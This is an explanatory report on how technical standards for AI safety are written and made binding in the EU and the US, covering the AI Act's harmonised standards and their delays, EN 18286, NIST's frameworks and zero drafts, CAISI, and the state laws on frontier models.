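# Technical standards for AI safety in the EU and the US: why they are hard to write and whether imperfect ones are worth having

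## What is a technical standard, and how does it become binding?

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, test methods or procedures for common and repeated use. Standards fix the size of a sheet of paper and the shape of a plug, and they give makers of boilers, toys and pacemakers an agreed way to show that their products are safe. Most standards are voluntary, so ignoring one does not in itself break the law. But some acquire legal weight because legislators, regulators, buyers or judges rely on them.

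Much of the interest in AI standards comes from the EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. Its strictest product duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are systems for uses the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring and law enforcement. The Act states in general terms what the providers of these systems (roughly, their makers) must achieve. For example, risk must be "acceptable" and accuracy "appropriate". The legislators left the technical detail to standards. The United States has no comparable federal law and relies mainly on voluntary guidance, so standards there gain force in other ways.

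### Limits, tests and procedures

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to standard setting under the AI Act, give a simple example from food safety. Experts can declare the risk of lead poisoning from a given food acceptable if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds less than a fixed number of parts per million of lead. People who know nothing about toxicology can then apply the rule.

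The number in that rule is a performance standard, which sets a result the product must reach. The instructions for drawing the sample and running the test are a test-method standard, which fixes how laboratories measure and report a property but not what result is good enough. A food company might also have to check its suppliers, keep records and investigate complaints. Such requirements form a process standard, which sets out what an organisation must do and document, regardless of the result. A factory can follow its process and still ship contaminated food, but it will probably discover the problem sooner than it would without the process.

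For an AI system that ranks job applicants, a performance standard could cap how often the system turns down qualified people, or cap the gap in that rate between men and women. A test-method standard would have to explain how to assemble test applicants who resemble those the system will rank, how to decide which of them are qualified, and how many times to run the test, so that two laboratories examining the same system get about the same result. A process standard could require the provider to list the ways the system might harm applicants, address them, and log what happens in use. The lead limit also depends on toxicologists knowing roughly how a dose of lead relates to harm, which makes a laboratory measurement informative about a child's health. A score on an AI test would need a similar link to harm outside the laboratory.

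Pouget and colleagues think the experts writing the AI Act standards are unlikely to produce numbers like the lead limit, because the Act covers too many kinds of system and nobody has decades of experience with these products. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's in-house science service, similarly says it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It proposes that standards instead govern how providers choose their metrics and thresholds and what evidence they must give for the choice. Both texts are forecasts, but they fit the first finished standard written for the AI Act, whose publication CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced in July 2026. It is a process standard on how a provider organises its quality management.

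### The European route

The EU has worked this way since 1985, under what it calls the "New Approach". Legislators write only the essential requirements for a type of product and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. These are European standards written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular EU law. Three organisations may write them: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical matters) and ETSI (for telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC are private-law organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, called JTC 21.

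The procedure has six steps. First, the Commission issues a standardisation request, which lists the legal provisions that need standards and sets a delivery date. The Commission adopted its AI request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and amended it in 2025 to match the final text, after the original delivery date of 30 April 2025 had passed. According to the Commission's FAQ, the request covers ten areas: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements). The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as large language models, but a high-risk system built on one must still meet the high-risk requirements.

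JTC 21 then drafts the standard. Its experts join through the national standards bodies, and neither CEN nor CENELEC pays them. Confidentiality rules forbid them to disclose the contents of working drafts. A draft moves on when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The choice of word matters because only requirements carry legal weight. The Joint Research Centre notes that a document made up of guidance and recommendations cannot support the legal effect that the EU attaches to harmonised standards.

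At the enquiry, the third step, the national bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Their comments often conflict, so the experts have to find a compromise or reject one country's comment and risk its "no" in the formal vote. Pouget and colleagues describe a third option, which is to drop the disputed material, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for. After the enquiry, the national bodies hold the formal vote. If they accept the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it, usually for sale.

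A published standard does not have legal effect on its own. In the sixth step, the Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies both the request and the law. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. This is called citation, and it gives the standard legal force from that date. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, but it became applicable under the AI Act only on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. During those three months, a company could buy the standard and follow it fully without gaining any legal advantage.

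### Who checks the drafts

Published accounts disagree about who does the assessment. Bisconti and Galisai describe the usual arrangement, in which independent consultants appointed by the Commission check how a draft corresponds to the law. CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* has these consultants examine a draft before the enquiry, during it and again before the formal vote, with 35 days for each report. If they find before the formal vote that the draft does not comply, the vote stops until the committee has dealt with the problem.

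The Commission assesses the standards for the AI Act itself, an exception that Bisconti and Galisai miss when they describe the general rule. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about secrecy and industry dominance in JTC 21. The Commission replied that it had decided "to rely on in-house expertise" for these standards. Its AI Office, which supervises the application of the Act, does the work with help from the Joint Research Centre. Pouget and colleagues also report that the Commission does its own assessment.

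The officials do use the consultants' checklist. Its criteria include that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests be reproducible, and that its requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The last criterion is a poor fit for a quality management standard, which is about the company by design. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, probably because the Act requires a quality management system. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tested the method on every existing draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

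Seven Commission officials had also registered as observers in JTC 21 at the time of the reply. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it falls short of the law. The Commission must then decide whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

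### What citation gives a company

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard "shall be presumed" to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's FAQ, it moves the burden of proof onto public authorities, who may still disprove conformity. The Commission somewhat overstated the effect in its reply to the Ombudsman, where it described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

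Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One has followed a cited standard on risk management, so an inspector who doubts the product has to show that it falls short of the law even though the company followed the standard. The other has devised its own method with the help of textbooks and legal opinions, as it is free to do. It must persuade the inspector that the method is adequate, and there are no agreed criteria for judging it. Bisconti and Galisai describe this as defending a proprietary approach "line by line". The standard may not be better engineering than the company's own method, but it costs less to defend and is easier to explain to a customer or an insurer, so most firms tend to follow it even though it is voluntary.

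The Act also gives providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as face recognition, a more direct incentive to use harmonised standards. A provider may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements in full. Otherwise it must have an outside body do the assessment.

The presumption applies only to the legal requirements the standard covers. Each harmonised standard therefore has an annex, called Annex ZA in the AI drafts, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. According to the European Commission's amended standardisation request, the Commission needs this information before it can cite a standard. Companies also need it to know which duties the presumption applies to. For example, EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, the duty to run a quality management system. A provider who follows it gains no presumption that its system's risks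 are acceptable under Article 9 or that its accuracy is appropriate under Article 15. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and invites litigation, and they want the mapping to be traceable clause by clause.

Because citation has these consequences, the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are written. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to harmonised standards that form part of the law. The Commission reads the 2024 ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of the law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so drafts and committee minutes can stay confidential. The rules that companies later rely on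 are therefore written largely out of public view, except during the enquiry, when outsiders can comment.

### What "acceptable" leaves open

Article 9 of the AI Act shows how much detail a standard may have to supply. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. Paragraph 5, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires that the residual risk, which remains after the provider has taken precautions, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall.

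The paragraph does set an order of work. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the ones it cannot eliminate, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that will use the system. However, the Act does not fix the level of remaining risk at which the provider may stop. The provider of the hiring software can always collect more data or add another human check, so at some stage it must decide for itself that the remaining chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant is small enough.

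Pouget and colleagues list what a standard could add. It could specify who must find the risk acceptable, such as the provider, the employer or the applicants. It could also specify who should make the judgement, for instance a team that knows both the technology and the field of use, and when they should consult those affected. It could describe ways to estimate the remaining risk and provide checklists of hazards that a competent practitioner should know. It could also set a numerical limit, as with lead.

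CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a JTC 21 draft that went out for enquiry in May 2026, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Providers must adopt a policy for setting their criteria for acceptable risk, then apply those criteria to individual risks and to the overall residual risk. Annexes discuss interference with fundamental rights and the objective evidence behind the criteria. Under its scope clause, the draft requires objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

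The draft covers much of the list but leaves out the number. Under it, the hiring company would have to write down its criterion, give evidence for it and test against it. Nothing in the scope clause stops a competitor with a similar product from following the same steps and choosing a laxer criterion. The draft may still change before the vote. It is also a horizontal standard, meaning it covers AI systems in every sector. Bisconti and Galisai argue that such standards cannot contain meaningful thresholds, because the rate of missed cases that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would put the numbers in separate standards for each sector, built on the common procedures.

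### The international bodies

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, operate at the international level, above the European organisations. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, writes standards for use worldwide, which have no legal force of their own. World trade rules encourage governments to build on international standards, and the European organisations can adopt an international text in full under agreements such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO.

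This shortcut has worked less well for AI than its users hoped. The best-known international text is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. The Commission concluded that it could not serve for Article 17, which covers quality management, because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. The Joint Research Centre had already noted that international standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom AI might harm. For example, a procedure designed to limit a bank's losses from a faulty credit model can fail to address the loss to an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own quality management standard.

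### The American route

In the United States, standards come mostly from private organisations: professional societies, trade associations and specialist bodies such as ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and consumer products. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, coordinates their work but generally doesn't write standards itself. It accredits the organisations that do, checks that their procedures are open and balanced, and represents the country in ISO.

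The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, handles the government's part. It researches measurement, brings companies and researchers together, and publishes guidance on AI and many other subjects. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with AI developers. Neither NIST nor CAISI can order a company to do anything or fine it for refusing. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own, and requires NIST to coordinate this.

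The US has no equivalent of the EU's Official Journal, where listing a standard creates a general presumption that those who follow it comply with the law. Voluntary standards instead gain force piecemeal. The most complete way is incorporation by reference, in which a legislature or agency names a private standard in a binding rule and everyone under that rule must follow it. Congress did this in 2008, when it made ASTM's toy safety standard mandatory. Federal agencies incorporate a particular edition of a standard, which is a drawback in a field that changes as fast as AI, because if the private body revises the text, the old edition stays in force until the agency acts again.

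Public procurement can make a standard binding on companies that sell to the government. When US federal agencies use cryptography to protect sensitive information, they must use products validated against a NIST standard, so companies that want to sell them encryption products need to have those products tested. Companies that sell only to private customers can ignore the standard unless those customers ask for the same certificate.

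State legislatures have also written standards into legal defences. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company that suffers a data breach a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Texas included a similar defence in its 2025 AI law. A company can ignore the framework, but it then loses the defence. This is the American mechanism closest to the European presumption of conformity, but it covers only the claims named in the statute and applies only in the state that passed it.

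Standards can also affect court cases without legislation. A negligence case usually turns on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what careful people in the trade do. Ignoring one therefore weakens a company's defence, while following one helps but does not guarantee success. The classic authority for this last point is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners had fitted radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

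## Why did the European standards miss their deadlines?

The Commission gave the European committee, JTC 21, about a third of the time a European standard usually takes, and the AI Act was not final for more than half of that time. JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Commission released a first draft of its standardisation request in May 2022, got it back in June with amendments and questions, and published a second draft in December. It adopted the final request on 22 May 2023, 23 months after the committee first met, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which left another 23 months to write the standards.

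That date passed without a finished standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gave August 2025 as the planned date but reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to adopt the texts in 2026. In October 2025 the two organisations set the last quarter of 2026 as their target. They adopted EN 18286 in July 2026. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a review of new rules by the law firm Arthur Cox, names the same decision. This first citation came almost 41 months after the request and 17.5 months after the original deadline.

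### What slowed the drafting

The deadline was unrealistic from the start. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforming the whole European standards system. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that it wants to cut the average time for a standard from about six years to four. Even four years is about twice as long as JTC 21 had. EN 18286 took less time than the current average, at five years and four months from the committee's first meeting, or less than three and a half years from the request.

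The committee also had no settled law to work from until Parliament and the Council adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, ten and a half months before the drafts were due. The Commission had partly allowed for this by asking, in its 2023 request, for ordinary European standards that the committee could later develop into harmonised ones. But a harmonised standard has to match the law paragraph by paragraph. The quality management draft, for example, takes its definitions of "provider" and "serious incident" from Article 3 of the Act and matches its clauses to the lettered points of Article 17, so the experts could not finish those parts until the legislators had settled the text of both articles.

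In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act again, including its rules on plans for monitoring a system after sale. JTC 21 had sent out a draft clause on that subject three weeks earlier. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), expected the proposal to have no significant effect on the drafting.

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the standards, so progress depends on how many hours the experts or their employers can spare. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions grants to CEN-CENELEC for the AI standards, and a fellowship programme for all kinds of information technology standards that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts. The average of roughly €8,000 each may cover travel and a few weeks of work, but not a year of an engineer's time.

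The committee's size also slowed the work. CEN-CENELEC says that JTC 21 has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including industry, small firms, universities and campaign groups. All of them can propose changes, and sustained opposition on important points prevents consensus, so a determined minority can delay a text for months.

Adopting finished international standards would have avoided much of this work, but the Joint Research Centre objected that they tend to protect the organisation using AI and not the people affected, so they could not simply be copied. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, whereas the JTC 21 drafts define it as the probability and severity of harm. Changing that definition alters every clause that requires a company to find, assess or reduce risks. According to Smith's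 *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office stated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully fit the Act. By then the committee had already used 12 of its 23 months.

JTC 21 reused existing standards where it could. Its quality management draft has an annex matching the draft's clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, and repeats that standard's wording on how to document failures to meet a requirement. But the draft's clause on a strategy for complying with the law has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 or in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

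It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. CEN and CENELEC later shrank the drafting group and dropped a vote in response, which suggests that they blamed the delays on the group's size and procedures. A smaller group would probably have finished sooner, but even it could not have finished a harmonised standard before June 2024.

### Delays under other product laws

Late standards are common in EU product law. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report on the Commission's reform, says new requirements often take effect before companies have the technical information they need to comply.

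The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, and it began to apply in May 2021. The Commission cited the first standards under it in July 2021, about two months after manufacturers had to comply, even though the field had decades of international standards to draw on. The Commission was still expanding the list in June 2026, when it added or amended references on subjects from biological evaluation to surgical implants, according to DQS's *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR*.

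The cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment, such as smart watches and baby monitors, are a closer parallel. They were due to apply in August 2024, but the standards were not ready, so the Commission postponed the rules by a year. It cited the standards in January 2025, about six months before the new date, with restrictions. For example, following the standards gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity if its product lets the user go without a password.

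The Cyber Resilience Act, a newer law that sets security requirements for hardware and software, was adopted in October 2024. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November 2026 as the publication date of the first supporting standard, about 25 months later. The gap between the AI Act's adoption and the publication of EN 18286 was also about 25 months. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the view that serious drafting starts when the law is final. If so, the 2023 request started the timetable a year too early.

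### The shortcut of October 2025

By mid-October 2025, more than five months after the deadline, JTC 21 had not released any draft harmonised standards for public consultation. The first, on quality management, went out on 30 October, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. Two weeks earlier, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the rest.

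CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. First, a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the text, would receive these drafts "for information and final comments". Second, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without the formal vote if it did well at the enquiry. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

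Committee members outside the small group had grounds to object to both changes. They lost the power to write the text, and their later comments might not affect the edition that companies would use. Suppose a national body points out at the enquiry that the draft on human oversight does not specify how much time a recruiter needs to review an automated rejection. Normally, the committee has to answer the comment before the formal vote, and the national body can vote "no" if the answer is poor. If CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they can publish the standard without fixing the gap.

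The two organisations replied that they had to balance speed against inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. They said the working groups would still see every draft and the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. They had also consulted the "Annex III organisations", which under EU law represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard setting. They called the measures temporary and promised that work on the next version would begin immediately after publication.

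The promise of a quick second version is the weakest part of this defence. A revision would have to pass through the same overstretched committee, and by then companies would have built their procedures around the first edition. The shortcut may not save much time either, because the Commission still has to assess each standard before citing it. If the enquiry comments reveal a real conflict with the Act, publishing the text unchanged only moves the dispute to the Commission.

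Complaints about openness continued after the package. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November 2026 that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop AI standards.

### What EN 18286 requires

The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), sets out the duties in detail, though the final wording may differ in places. It defines quality as compliance with the law, whereas ISO 9001 also counts customers' expectations. Software that ranks job applicants may please an employer, but under the draft's definition it is of poor quality if it discriminates unlawfully.

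The requirements run from clause 4 to clause 10. Clause 4 requires the provider to work out which legal duties apply, decide which of its AI systems the quality system covers, and write a compliance strategy. For each legal requirement, the provider chooses between a cited harmonised standard, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), another standard, and its own method. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice in its technical documentation, with objective evidence that the system meets the requirement.

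Clause 5 makes top management responsible for a quality policy and for assigning roles. One role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures to control risks. Clause 6 requires verifiable quality objectives and a plan for what could go wrong in the quality system itself. Clause 7 requires the provider to supply enough staff, skills and time, keep evidence that its people are competent, and tell the authorities when a system presents a risk.

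Clause 8 deals most directly with the product. The provider must run a risk management system, set up procedures for handling data, and turn the law's general terms into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. It must then test the system against those requirements. Its test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the provider chooses the figures itself, as in the risk management draft.

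The draft is less strict about consultation, recommending only that providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. An example in the same clause calls it "essential" to consult workers when developing a recruitment system, but examples are not binding.

Clause 9 covers the period after development. The provider must keep track of versions, check its suppliers, review changes and monitor the system in use. It must report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases. Clause 10 requires regular reviews of whether the quality system works, and an extra review if the investigation of a serious incident finds that it was inadequate.

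The draft's Annex ZA matches these clauses to every lettered point of Article 17(1). It also lists the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation, and Article 72, on monitoring after sale. It leaves out Article 17(2), which lets smaller providers implement the duties in proportion to their size. The entry for risk management is conditional on the provider using a risk management system that complies with Article 9.

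### The rest of the programme

EN 18286 refers to several sister standards but does not make any of them compulsory, which probably helped JTC 21 finish it first. Other drafts depend more on one another. For example, the draft on datasets incorporates requirements from the draft on bias, so a delay to the bias draft can also delay the datasets draft.

The table lists the main documents, with a date for each stage in the last column. Most of the numbers come from the October 2025 quality management draft. "EN" marks a European standard, and "pr" marks a draft.

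| Number | Subject | Role under the AI Act | Stage and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | At enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | Draft, October 2025 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Supports the dataset standard | Draft, October 2025 |
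| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | Draft, October 2025 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | Draft, October 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft, October 2025 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events during operation | Supports record-keeping and monitoring | Draft, October 2025 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language-processing systems | Supports the accuracy standard | Draft, October 2025 |
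| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | Supports the accuracy standard | Draft, October 2025 |

The programme also includes a framework for conformity assessment. The October 2025 draft gives it the dataset standard's number, evidently by mistake. An overview of the whole set of standards is in preparation. StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards* describes this overview as purely informative, so following it will not give a company a presumption of conformity.

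In its review of 2 December 2026, Arthur Cox reported the citation of only one AI standard, EN 18286. On that evidence, a provider could rely on a cited standard for only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. The subjects without one included accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where the law sets requirements for the AI system itself, not just for how the company is organised.

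### How the Omnibus moved the dates

The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of standards or other support tools, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. This would have spared companies from having to comply without a standard, but it would also have let the pace of a private committee influence when a public law took effect. The legislators instead made those two dates the fixed start dates.

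The result is the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, it postpones the high-risk rules to allow time for standards and other support. It took effect on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to start. The duties for the listed high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

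The start date for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component even if its maker markets it as saving energy, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide.

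The delay will affect some systems even after it ends. Systems put into service before the new dates come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that puts its hiring software into service in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore stay outside those duties for years. It is less clear how this applies to public authorities.

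Without the Omnibus, the duties would have begun ten weeks before the Commission cited EN 18286. With it, providers have about 13.5 months to implement the standard, slightly less than the 15 months the original timetable allowed for all the standards. They will have less time for the risk management standard, prEN 18228. EN 18286 took 11.5 months from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be cited in spring 2027, about seven months before the December deadline, though skipping a vote could bring that forward.

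Companies need that time because adopting a finished standard takes work. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) examines this problem through interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, with particular attention to start-ups and smaller firms. A small firm that waits for the cited risk management standard before starting may have only those seven months to apply it and fix any problems its tests reveal, while also setting up the quality system that EN 18286 describes.

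## What has the United States produced, and can it be enforced?

NIST published its main guidance on AI risk in January 2023, nearly four years before the EU cited its first AI standard, but the guidance is voluntary. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind the largest AI developers. Those laws mostly hold a developer to a safety plan it writes itself.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

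Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. It sets out a process for any organisation that builds or uses AI, whatever its industry, and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the company whose software ranks job applicants, "govern" means deciding who is responsible for the software's risks and training those people. "Map" means working out whom the software affects and how it could harm them, for example by marking down people with career gaps. "Measure" means choosing and running tests for those harms. "Manage" means deciding which problems to fix first and whether to release the software at all.

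The framework sets no pass marks. NIST says this is because risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation will accept, depends on the use, the law and the organisation, and changes over time. A company therefore documents its own tolerance under "map", then checks under "measure" that the remaining risk stays within it. The European draft on risk management works in much the same way. But a European inspector will be able to ask for the company's records, whereas an American company is not accountable to anyone under the framework unless a contract or another law incorporates it.

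In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text or images. The profile lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions, again without scores that a system must reach. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) writes that many organisations already treat the framework as the "lodestar" for their AI governance. This is a lawyer's impression rather than a count of users, and it comes from a note encouraging clients to engage with NIST.

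### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The US institute also drafted guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

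In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the industry's main contact in government for testing and voluntary standards, with a focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new mission also included assessing foreign models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

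The change affected the institute's priorities more than its powers. Developers still give it access only by agreement. CAISI's tests can reveal a dangerous capability, but no American standard sets a limit on that capability, so a developer cannot fail the tests in any legal sense.

### The zero drafts

NIST began its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 because, it reports, it kept hearing that AI standards take too long and that many of the people whose knowledge they need do not take part in standards committees. NIST collects public comments, writes as complete a draft as it can, and gives it to a private standards body as a proposal. Much of the consultation therefore happens at the start, when anyone can take part by email. Outsiders have much less access to the work of the European committee, whose working drafts are confidential.

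The first full draft came out in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) explains that NIST will revise the text and then submit it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international AI subcommittee. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts, the usual negotiation begins, with NIST as "just one voice among many". NIST's work can therefore save time on the first draft, but the international bodies may still take years to complete the remaining steps and may change the text.

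The draft covers the public documents in which a developer describes a dataset or a model. It recommends that organisations document their work throughout development and spread the task across several people. It also provides a template for each type of document. The model template has eight fields: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Identification is required, governance is recommended, and the other six, including evaluation, are optional. The dataset template has seven fields and also requires only identification.

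A developer could therefore satisfy the main template with a document that identifies the model but leaves out every safety test. An annex offers a default profile with more detailed fields and more requirements, but organisations can modify or replace the profile where it does not suit them. The stated reason for this flexibility is that the draft has to fit a range of organisations and models. The draft still helps readers compare documents, because a developer that chooses to publish test results must put them in the evaluation field.

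The draft also leaves out whole AI systems. It treats a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the separate filters that check a chatbot's answers before a user sees them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, criticised this omission in an earlier version, arguing that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST replies in the July draft that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature. That is a fair reason not to standardise them yet, but a conforming document may contain nothing about the filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison.

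The second zero draft, on testing and evaluation, matters more for the state laws, but it is further behind. NIST (2025) asked for comments on an outline by September 2025, and at the end of July 2026 its project page still listed only an outline. The finished document will help organisations plan their testing but will not focus on specific test methods, so it will not specify how two laboratories should run the same test. In its first 16 months, the project produced one full draft and one outline, and submitted nothing to a standards body.

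### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched its newest programme on 17 February 2026. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as writing code, managing email or shopping. The launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, sets out three pillars.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts. The first is industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and tries to keep the United States influential in international bodies. The second is open protocols, the shared rules that let agents from different makers work together. The National Science Foundation funds some of their development. The third is research on security and identity. For example, a bank that receives a payment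 order from an agent needs to know who owns the agent and what the owner has allowed it to do. NIST also promises security evaluations that consumers can use to compare products.

At its launch the initiative consisted mostly of consultations. CAISI had asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST wanted comments on agent identity by 2 April. Listening sessions for finance, health care and education were to start in April. NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead" but gave no titles or dates. According to Pillsbury, the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing standards can apply to agents. This could help the bank fairly soon, but it would not settle how reliable an agent must be before a company lets it move money.

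### What the state laws measure against

The three state laws on developers apply to very large models. Illinois, for example, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These laws would almost certainly not cover the maker of the hiring software, although the EU treats its product as high-risk. Two other California laws deal with auditors.

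| Law | Whom it covers | What they must measure up to | Starting date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Their own published framework | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Their own published framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers and their auditors | The developer's own framework; general auditing standards for the auditor | January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
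| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Criteria that a state agency must write | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls required by state law | "Widely recognized industry standards", where they exist | January 2029 |

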